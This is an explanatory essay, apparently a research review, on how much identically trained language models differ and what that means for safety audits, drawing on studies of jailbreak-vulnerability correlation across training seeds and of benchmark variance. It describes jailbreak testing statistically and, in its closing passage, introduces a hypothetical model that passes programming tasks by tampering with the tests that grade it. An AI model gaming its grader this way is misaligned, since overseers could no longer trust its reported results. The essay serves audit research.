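# Does it make AI models easier to audit if training runs converge to the same solution?

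## What an audit of one training run can be used for

The developer of a large language model chooses the data, architecture and settings, but random numbers determine the network's starting values and the order of the training data. Two models that differ only in those random numbers can have nearly the same accuracy on a benchmark and still give different answers to individual prompts, including requests they should refuse. An auditor, someone who checks whether a model is safe to use, normally sees only one of these models.

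Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much training runs differ in their vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that word a harmful request so as to get past a model's safety training. They started with three one-billion-parameter models for each of 25 training corpora. The three models for each corpus differed only in their random seed. They then gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts twenty times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. These rates correlated at 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement, between two models that shared the same pretraining and differed only in the seed of the safety training. The correlation was 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same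 data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, between models pretrained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against a model pretrained separately on the same data in only 27% of cases.

What has an auditor of the first model learned about the second? Would audits become easier if developers could make training come out the same way each time, and if so, would the benefit justify giving up some capability?

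### From recipe to checkpoint

A language model is a function with a very large number of weights, which are values adjusted during training and fixed afterward. It passes text through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The intermediate numbers the layers compute, called activations, change with every input.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next at each point in an enormous amount of text. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of text to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing dangerous ones. Post-training adds such habits. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences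 between answers to push the model towards the ones they like. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that methods of this kind all change the data the model effectively learns from, and so shape its internals only indirectly. Many different settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well, and training arrives at one of them.

From here on, a *recipe* is everything the developer chooses before training (data, architecture, objective and settings) except the random seed. A *run* is one execution of a recipe from start to finish. The *seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. A *checkpoint* is the set of weights saved at one moment of a run. Developers deploy checkpoints, and auditors test them.

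The seed does not control everything that varies between runs, because hardware adds some randomness. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts that they compute in parallel, and, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains, the result depends on the order in which the parts are added.

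The error is tiny at first. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured an output difference of 0.003% for a single operation. But each training step builds on the result of the last, and the same paper found that changing one bit of the starting weights was enough to produce a vastly different final model. This kind of randomness has no seed to fix, so a developer can only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15% with the software library the paper tested. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that switching it off works within one type of GPU but not between types. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli and colleagues held the sources of randomness fixed in turn. They got runs that agreed on every prediction on an ordinary processor, but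 some disagreement remained on the accelerators people use for training, whatever they tried.

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. After identical safety training, the jailbreak profiles of the three same-seed models had an average correlation of 0.844. The correlation was 0.814 for models trained from different seeds with the same recipe, and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Recording the seed is therefore not enough to recreate the model an auditor examined, so someone has to keep the checkpoint.

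The finished model also introduces randomness when it samples each word of an answer from a probability distribution. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at a mean rate of 19.4% at the usual sampling setting and 7.8% at the most deterministic one. An auditor can average out this randomness by asking one checkpoint the same question many times, but that doesn't address how the checkpoint differs from models from other runs of the same training recipe.

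### What "the same solution" can mean

The claim that two runs converged to the same solution may be about behaviour, meaning that both models give the same output for every input. It may instead be about representations, meaning that both models' activations form the same pattern, up to a rotation of the coordinate axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) uses "the same features" in this sense, to mean that some rotation aligns the two models' feature directions, which are directions in activation space that stand for concepts. The claim can also be about weights, meaning that both models have the same weights up to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't alter the function the model computes.

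A network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output shows how these claims relate. Each hidden unit applies the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For positive $x$ the first unit supplies the answer and for negative $x$ the second does, so the network simply returns $x$. Now swap the two units, double the weight going into one of them and halve the weight coming out:

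$$A'(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$$

The output is still $x$. Reordering hidden units is harmless whatever function they apply. Rescaling works for ReLU because doubling what goes in doubles what comes out, and it fails for functions such as tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Two models with the same weights up to reordering and rescaling must therefore behave identically. The reverse does not hold. Take

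$$B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 1$$

which also returns $x$ every time (for $x = 3$ it computes $2 - 0 + 1$, for $x = 0$ it computes $0 - 1 + 1$). The units of $A$ switch on and off at 0 and those of $B$ at 1, and no reordering or rescaling moves that point. The representations differ too: the activations of $A$ have a bend at 0 where those of $B$ run straight, so no rotation turns one set into the other. An auditor who wrote of $A$ that "the first unit fires when the input is positive" would be wrong about $B$, although no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two apart.

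Matching representations do not guarantee matching behaviour either. Changing the minus sign between the two hidden units of $A$ to a plus leaves the units themselves unchanged, but the network then returns the absolute value of $x$ instead.

The scope for cases like $B$ depends on the network. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) describes a 1992 theorem by Sussmann about networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and no redundant parts. If two such networks compute the same function, their weights must be identical, up to swapping units and flipping their signs. Networks with redundant parts can compute the same function with weights that differ in other ways. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks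 on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different random starts gave six distinct solutions in two families, and the representations of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. They also showed that wider networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated representations, for instance when units that have no effect on the output dominate the activations. The possible difference between representations grows with width up to a limit. Under certain conditions, the version of a network with the smallest weights has a unique geometry, but this doesn't establish whether ordinary training of a large model finds that version.

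Even a single checkpoint can have more than one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR perfectly and then listed every circuit, or sub-network, that might explain its behaviour. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. So if two auditors find different circuits in two training runs, the runs may still have converged to the same solution.

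### Four uses, and what each one needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices, and recommends that auditors look at whole companies. The part that concerns training runs is narrower and consists of testing a checkpoint and drawing a conclusion from the results.

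The simplest conclusion an audit can support is that the tested checkpoint is fit for release, and this doesn't require training runs to converge. The auditor tests the same weights that the developer ships, so the verdict would stand even if a second run of the recipe produced a model that refused nothing. But the verdict does require proof that users still get those weights. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had commercial language models play venture investors and measured how they treated founders of different genders, origins and universities. A year after the 2025 audit, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size. Brundage and colleagues propose the right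 remedy, which doesn't depend on convergence: findings should state explicit validity conditions and lapse when those conditions stop holding.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign, contains a formal route for clearing a retrained or sibling model on the strength of an earlier audit. For a given risk, a developer may class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, and there are no known differences, such as in architecture, propensities or safety measures, that would materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip independent external evaluation of the new model for that risk.

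Two runs of the same recipe would usually meet the benchmark and architecture conditions easily. The resulting models could still differ in their propensities, but only known differences count, and a developer who has tested only the reference model has had no chance to find any. The Code does call for a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty. To set that margin sensibly, the developer needs to estimate how much the property in question varies between runs of the recipe, which an audit of a single run can't show.

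Developers might also use an audit to predict the result of a run that hasn't started. They can forecast a planned model's loss quite well from its size and data, but, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, nobody knows the finished system's exact properties and capabilities in advance. Past audits help predict these only if the new run reaches a solution similar to those of the audited runs.

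Finally, an auditor might draw a conclusion about the training recipe itself, such as that one corpus produces safer models than another. Chang and colleagues found that when such a comparison used only one model per corpus, it ranked the two corpora in the opposite order from the average of all the models 23.4% of the time.

Some notation makes the difference between these uses exact. Let $P_r$ be the audited property of run $r$, say the percentage of jailbreaks that work, and write

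$$P_r = \mu + \varepsilon_r$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all runs of the recipe and $\varepsilon_r$ is whatever is peculiar to this run, with standard deviation $\sigma$. An audit measures $P_r$, which is all that clearing the checkpoint requires. Clearing a sibling $s$ requires $P_s$, and for independent runs the gap between $P_s$ and $P_r$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Predicting a future run from a past one runs into the same gap. A claim about the recipe concerns $\mu$, which a single run typically misses by about $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is small for the property at issue, one audit serves every purpose, but one audit cannot reveal whether $\sigma$ is small. In the jailbreak experiment a single model sat about 3.4 percentage points from the average for its corpus, counting variation from both stages of training, while the corpora themselves differed from one another by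 about 3.5.

How much convergence an auditor needs also depends on how precise the finding is. In every round of Facchini's tests, every model from every company gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the size of the preference changed from each model to its successor. An auditor who had tested one model could have warned that its successor probably had the same bias, but would have needed to test the successor to learn how large the bias was.

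### The case for convergence

If runs of one recipe came out alike in their internal workings as well as their behavior, auditors could reuse findings from one run on another. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a network performs, this idea is known as the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the effort to understand language models "practically doomed to failure" without universality, because each network could then have its own procedure for every task. That is too strong for an auditor who has one checkpoint to clear and can study it directly, but it is about right for anyone who hopes to build up knowledge from model to model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more hopeful,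 arguing that whatever many systems share should depend on the features common to all of them, and so should have a simpler description than any single model.

Tools built for one run would also carry over to others. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Both take work to build and check, so reusing them would help a developer who retrains often. The best evidence that tools can be reused this way comes from *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which used a learned map to transfer a direction found in one model's activations to a second model. The transferred direction steered or read the second model about as well as that model's own direction did. This held across five model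 families and from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The experiments covered linear directions and a linear probe, but not sparse autoencoder features or circuits.

Convergence also makes anomalies easier to detect. If ten runs of a recipe agree closely and an eleventh refuses a different set of requests, something probably happened to the eleventh, such as a hardware fault or someone secretly adding examples to its training data. When healthy runs disagree as much as those of Chang and colleagues did, an unusual pattern of refusals isn't evidence of such a problem.

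An audit of one training run can be reused for another only if the runs converge in whatever the audit relied on. Similar behaviour supports reusing a refusal rate, but reusing a probe requires similar representations, and reusing an edit to particular weights requires similar weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, where models share algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form that would let detailed findings and methods transfer more readily. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found something close to the weak form in two models of program code. The same concepts had their own circuitry in both models, but the models processed them at different depths and built up the circuits differently over the layers.

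The agreement also has to hold under different measures of similarity, since *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges that apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure used. And it has to hold on the inputs the auditor cares about. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, a tool that reads one kind of text transferred poorly between models when the map between them was fitted on another kind. An auditor who aligns two models on harmless conversation is therefore not justified in moving a detector of dangerous requests from one to the other.

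Runs of one recipe with different seeds are the natural place to test this. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that if findings generalise anywhere, they should at least generalise across such runs. Even if they do, a developer may have to give up some capability to get runs that agree. Runs can also share a flaw, and comparing them will not reveal it.

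## Comparing what identically trained models do

The most direct way to test whether two runs of a training recipe converged in behaviour is to give both models the same inputs and compare their outputs. The result depends on how detailed the comparison is. Two models with the same average score can differ in their individual answers, and two that choose the same answers can assign them quite different probabilities.

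An auditor can compare identically trained models by their average scores, the probabilities they assign to each possible next word, or their responses to individual prompts. The right choice depends on the finding the auditor wants to reuse. If the finding is that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, agreement between the models' average refusal rates is enough, but a finding about one particular request can be reused only if the models respond to that request in the same way.

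### Average scores

To measure how much an average score varies, a developer trains the same recipe several times with different seeds, scores every model on the same test and takes the standard deviation of the scores. Few people do this with large models, because every extra run costs as much as the first. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of seven billion parameters on 210 billion tokens (words or word fragments) each. All ten saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. These are some of the results, in percentage points, with the spread between runs averaged over 21 checkpoints saved during training:

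| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score | Standard deviation between runs | 95% margin of error for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.74 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.98 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 8.30 |

The standard formula for the margin of error of a score $S$ on $N$ questions is $1.96\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$, which anyone can compute from a single model. It estimates how much the score would change with a new set of similar questions, not with a new training run. Scores vary less between runs because every run answers the same questions, many of which are so easy or so hard that nearly every run gets the same result. An auditor can't convert the margin of error into the variation between runs, because the ratio between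 them depends on the benchmark. The margin is about 1.2 times the standard deviation between runs on a mathematics benchmark and almost five times on PIQA.

Madaan and colleagues recommend scoring models by the probability they give to the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. On HellaSwag, this raised the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation from 608 to 1,921. Part of that gain comes from chance, because a model that guesses among four options gives the right one a probability of 0.25. When only the score above chance is counted, switching to probabilities lowers the ratio on HellaSwag from about 390 to about 230 but raises it on COPA from 14 to 46. Probabilities are therefore sometimes the more sensitive measure, but less reliably than the published ratios suggest.

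Smaller models trained on less data can vary more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Scores differed between runs by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on FDA, a test of retrieving facts from a text. HellaSwag was again among the more stable tests. Substantial variation remained when the data order was the same and only the starting weights changed. These figures are gaps between runs, so they look larger than standard deviations would. The best and worst of eight draws from a bell curve are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so a 4-point gap is roughly comparable to a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

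A standard deviation can also hide the occasional run that goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of repeated training runs, extends an existing set of language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds at every size, except for two of the ten largest models. Those two fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only models whose loss spiked during training. An auditor who had trained only three or four models of that size could easily have missed both.

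Some apparent variation between runs comes from the test. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between training seeds on measures of gender bias, and suspected that the benchmarks were too small and too poor to be reliable. Random sampling of answers also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports scoring each of nine models twenty times without retraining, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The standard deviation ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and the variation was largest on two mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions. Before attributing a gap between two runs to training, an auditor should test each checkpoint several times to see how much its score varies.

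Healthy runs have similar average scores when the tests are large and measurements are repeated. Chang and colleagues scored all 75 pretrained models underlying their jailbreak experiment on ten benchmarks. Among models trained on the same data, the ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points. For the corpus they studied most closely, the mean was 57.9%.

### Output distributions

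An average test score uses very little of what a language model produces. Comparing the probabilities that two models assign to every possible next token doesn't require a test with correct answers, and it can detect differences too small to change which token a model ranks as most likely.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are two models' probabilities for the next token $s$, then

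$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" one run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "a" a probability of 0.1, while another run gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With the first run as $p$, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.037. The divergence depends on the order of the runs, and swapping them here gives about 0.044.

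Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, turned this into a measure for a whole recipe. They take the divergence between two models trained with different seeds, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, average it over pairs of seeds and over many contexts $c$, and put a minus sign in front so that higher values mean closer agreement:

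$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{conv}] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big]$$

They applied it to five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text held back from training. As the runs learned, their agreement went through four phases rather than rising steadily.

Until about step 16 of 143,000, the runs resembled one another because the models had hardly changed from their starting point, where every token gets roughly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, agreement rose sharply because every run was learning the same token frequencies, without yet using context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, the models began to use the preceding text, and the runs moved apart just as sharply. After that they slowly became more alike again. The start of this last phase coincided with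 the appearance of induction heads, parts of a model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, although the only evidence for this is the timing.

Runs of the larger models came back together faster, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The paper doesn't give a model size at which this reconvergence begins. Its largest model had 410 million parameters, so applying the trend to the much larger models that companies deploy is an extrapolation.

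Every model's predictions kept improving throughout training, even while the runs were moving apart. This is possible because only a perfect fit to the data would force all runs to give the same probabilities. Until then, two models can have the same loss but make different errors, so a falling loss is not evidence that runs are converging.

Agreement also varied across words. Runs came to agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, they agreed less after training than before it. A dangerous request often differs from a harmless one in a few uncommon nouns, so a divergence averaged over ordinary text will probably make two runs look more alike than they are on such requests. Fehlauer and colleagues handle this by averaging over one class of tokens at a time, and an auditor could similarly average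 over a set of sensitive prompts.

The measure requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, as runs of one recipe do. Its advantage over correlation is that correlation can make models look either less or more alike than they are. Two untrained models have nearly identical outputs, since both are close to uniform, but their correlation is near zero because the small deviations from uniform are random noise. Two models that rank words in exactly the same way, but with very different confidence, can have a correlation near one.

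### Individual prompts

For multiple-choice questions, the simplest comparison is how often two runs choose the same option. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which the two models agree and $a_0$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each PolyPythias model with the model of the same size trained from seed 0. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. With four options chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to only about 62% of the questions, despite their similar accuracy.

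The same paper compares each finished model with earlier checkpoints of its own run. For checkpoints saved between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when less than a tenth of training was done, kappa was also about 0.5. Finished models from different seeds therefore agreed with each other in their answers about as much as a finished model agreed with its own early checkpoints.

None of these models had learned to refuse anything, unlike the 150 models in the jailbreak experiment of Chang and colleagues. Twenty answers to a prompt give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails to refuse it, so even two copies of one model would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers divided the measured correlation $r$ by the reliability of the two sets of measurements:

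$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

A model's reliability $\rho$ is how well one half of its answers predicts the other half, adjusted to the full twenty answers. In one set of twelve models it was about 0.945. Dividing by 0.945 to correct for measurement noise raises the correlation between models that shared a pretraining run from 0.930 to 0.984, and the correlation between separately pretrained models from 0.767 to 0.81. Noise therefore explains nearly all of the disagreement between models from the same pretraining run, but only a small part of the disagreement between models from different runs.

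The corrected correlations for the main comparisons were:

| What the two models have in common | Corpora tested | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different seeds for safety training | 25 | 0.984 |
| The same data and the same seed, pretrained separately | 1 | 0.844 |
| The same data and starting weights, in a different data order | 1 | 0.822 |
| The same data in the same order, from different starting weights | 1 | 0.822 |
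| The same data, with a different pretraining seed | 25 | 0.811 |
| Different data and a different pretraining seed | 25 | 0.779 |

Pretraining the model again lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The first drop appeared in all 25 corpora, ranging from 0.145 to 0.209. It also appeared when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public datasets.

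A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so an auditor can learn something about one run from findings about another. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model and tried them on a second. The prompts worked 93% as often on a model pretrained separately on the same data, and 92% as often on a model pretrained on different data. Results for individual prompts were less dependable. Of the prompts that succeeded against one model at least nine times in ten, 61% did so against a separately pretrained model, compared with 75% against a model that shared the same pretraining run.

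Much of the agreement between separate runs arises because some prompts are harder for any model to refuse. The researchers could estimate and subtract this general difficulty for 1,212 of the prompts. The gap in correlation between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only the data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So the high correlation between separate runs mostly reflects weaknesses common to all these models, and comparatively little of it is specific to the recipe. The runs differed in behaviour even though the internal direction that controls refusal in one run usually also controlled it in another after a suitable rotation.

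The corpus mattered more for how often a model failed than for which prompts it failed on. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the corpus runs from 12% to 70%. A correlation cannot detect differences in average failure rate, because two models would correlate perfectly even if one failed exactly ten percentage points more often than the other on every prompt. Anyone comparing two runs should therefore report the difference in average rates alongside the correlation.

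The pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took a model with one safety-training seed and looked for the most similar pattern among the models with the other seed. The best match came from the same pretraining run all 75 times. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, it was still correct 98% of the time. Identifying the corpus of a run the method had not seen was much harder. The method succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with two expected from guessing. An auditor could use this test to check whether a deployed model descends from the pretraining run they examined. So far it has worked only between models that received the same safety training with different seeds, and more extensive fine-tuning might erase the pattern.

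One main weakness of the experiment is that the automated judge, which decided whether each answer was a refusal, often mistook refusals for compliance. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after the researchers corrected it using human labels. These errors could exaggerate the effect of sharing a pretraining run, because models that share one write nearly identical answers and the judge would make the same mistake on both. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. With their labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher for pairs that shared a pretraining run, compared with 0.203 higher with the judge's labels for the same answers. The 95% interval for the difference under human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

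The other weakness is that the largest models had only one billion parameters, and all came from one family of pretraining runs and one method of safety training. On the one corpus tested at three sizes, pretraining again lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The smaller drop at one billion would fit Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models reconverge more, but three pretraining runs at each size provide only weak evidence of a trend. Repeating the experiment at seven billion parameters would be expensive, since each of Madaan and colleagues' ten runs at that size took about 15,000 hours of GPU time.

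### Why the same seed gives a different model

Chang and colleagues retrained a model twice with the same seed, so only the hardware's rounding of sums could vary. Agreement among the three models was only slightly higher than among models trained on the same corpus from different seeds. The same-seed pairs had correlations of 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, compared with 0.793 to 0.833 for different seeds.

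Even this small advantage may not mean much. On harmless prompts, same-seed models agreed slightly less than models from different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851. One additional model shared only the original's starting weights, and another shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing detectably affected the jailbreak correlation. The comparison used very few pretraining runs, so it could have missed a small effect.

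Same-seed runs diverge because training amplifies small differences. Each step computes a correction to the weights from their current values, so two runs with slightly different weights compute slightly different corrections, which usually makes the next difference larger. Chang and colleagues measured this in short test runs from one seed. After one step, nearly all blocks of weights differed between runs, by about 2.5 parts per million overall. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. It grew by roughly 9% per step on average, a rate at which it doubles about every eight steps.

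The growth then levels off, because there is a limit to how different two sets of weights normally become. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal overall size lie about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, times that size apart. Finished models from different seeds were 1.42 apart on this scale. The first same-seed rerun ended 1.34 from the original, which is 94% of the way to being unrelated. The different responses to prompts show that the behaviour changed too. The distance between weights could not show this alone, since reordering hidden units can move the weights a long way without changing any output.

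The effect of the one-bit change to a starting weight in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* grew in the same way. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier with and without the change, keeping every source of randomness switched off. The accuracy of the two models differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.3 points after two and 10.4 points after three. By the end both were about 90% accurate, but across many such pairs, the two models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. They disagreed on 10.7% when the researchers varied the starting weights, the data order and every other source of randomness together.

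This explains why fixing one source of randomness achieves so little. Any source that changes the weights even slightly causes the full divergence, and the remaining sources add almost nothing. Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* and found that the effect depends on how long training lasts. Summers and Dinneen saw the same pattern outside image classification, in a small language model. Chang and colleagues list *The Butterfly Effect* (Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) among several studies in which runs with every seed fixed still diverged because of hardware randomness or one tiny early disturbance.

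Finished models also tend to vary less when randomness enters training later. Summers and Dinneen also trained models identically at first and then introduced randomness. When they introduced it after 50 of the 500 passes through the data, the finished models varied almost as much as when it was there from the beginning. The variation gradually shrank as they delayed it further. The jailbreak results fit this pattern. Models that shared all of pretraining and diverged only during safety training had little training left in which to become different, and their correlation was 0.984.

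### How averages agree when answers do not

The amplification changes which model a run produces without making the model noticeably better or worse. For most of training, Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns stayed within about 0.01 of the original runs' average loss on held-out text, which was around 2.66 at the end. The losses were this close even though the models disagreed a lot on individual prompts.

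Jordan had already found the explanation for image classifiers by training one small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. To check whether the high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

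The runs did not all get the same images wrong, and whether a run got one image wrong was almost independent of whether it got another wrong. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. Separate runs still tend to make errors on the same images, because a hard image is hard for all of them.

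Independent errors mostly cancel in an average. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get question $i$ wrong, on a test of $n$ questions. If errors on different questions are independent, the variance of the score between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The chance that exactly one of two runs gets question $i$ right is $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Writing $d$ for the average of this chance over all questions, the standard deviation of the score becomes

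$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 questions and $d$ equal to 10%, two runs differ on about a thousand questions, but the standard deviation of their scores is only 0.22 percentage points, or 22 questions. The differences split almost evenly between questions that only the first run got right and those that only the second did. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers come close to this prediction, as they disagreed on 10.7% of 10,000 images and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.26 points.

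The formula also shows that an auditor can learn little from matching averages. On a large test, two runs will have nearly the same score whether they disagree on 2% of the questions or on 20%. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to keep each run's answers and compare them question by question.

Errors on different questions don't cancel out when they rise and fall together from run to run. Jordan found that this happens when training is unstable and when test images are unlike those in the training data. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

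Jailbreak prompts, which people design to be unlike the requests in safety training, seem to be another such case. A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation between runs can be at most 0.5 on any one prompt. If the differences between runs were independent across 3,212 prompts, the standard deviation of the average failure rate would be at most $0.5/\sqrt{3212}$, or 0.9 percentage points. In the experiment of Chang and colleagues, a single model's average typically differed from the average for its corpus by about 3.4 points. Some models were therefore generally easier to jailbreak than others trained with the same recipe, although their benchmark averages differed by little more than half a point.

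## Variation added by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers rarely pretrain a large model twice, but they often fine-tune the same pretrained model again to add data or fix a fault. An auditor is therefore more likely to face a model that has been fine-tuned again than one that has been retrained from scratch. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, repeating only the safety training barely changed which prompts worked, with a correlation of 0.984. In other experiments, copies of one pretrained model learned quite different rules from the same examples when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

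### What the seed still controls

When every copy starts from the same pretrained weights, fewer things vary at random. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, every run uses the same examples, but the seed sets their order and the starting values of any weights the developer adds. These might be a new output layer that sorts texts into categories, or adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed. In the safety training of Chang and colleagues, the seed changed only the order of the examples.

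In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It makes several attempts at each task, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The random seed affects which attempts the model makes, so two runs with identical tasks but different seeds train the model on different examples.

This can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of one in a thousand of passing a programming task by tampering with the tests that grade it. The probability that $n$ attempts include no tampering is

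$$(1-p)^n$$

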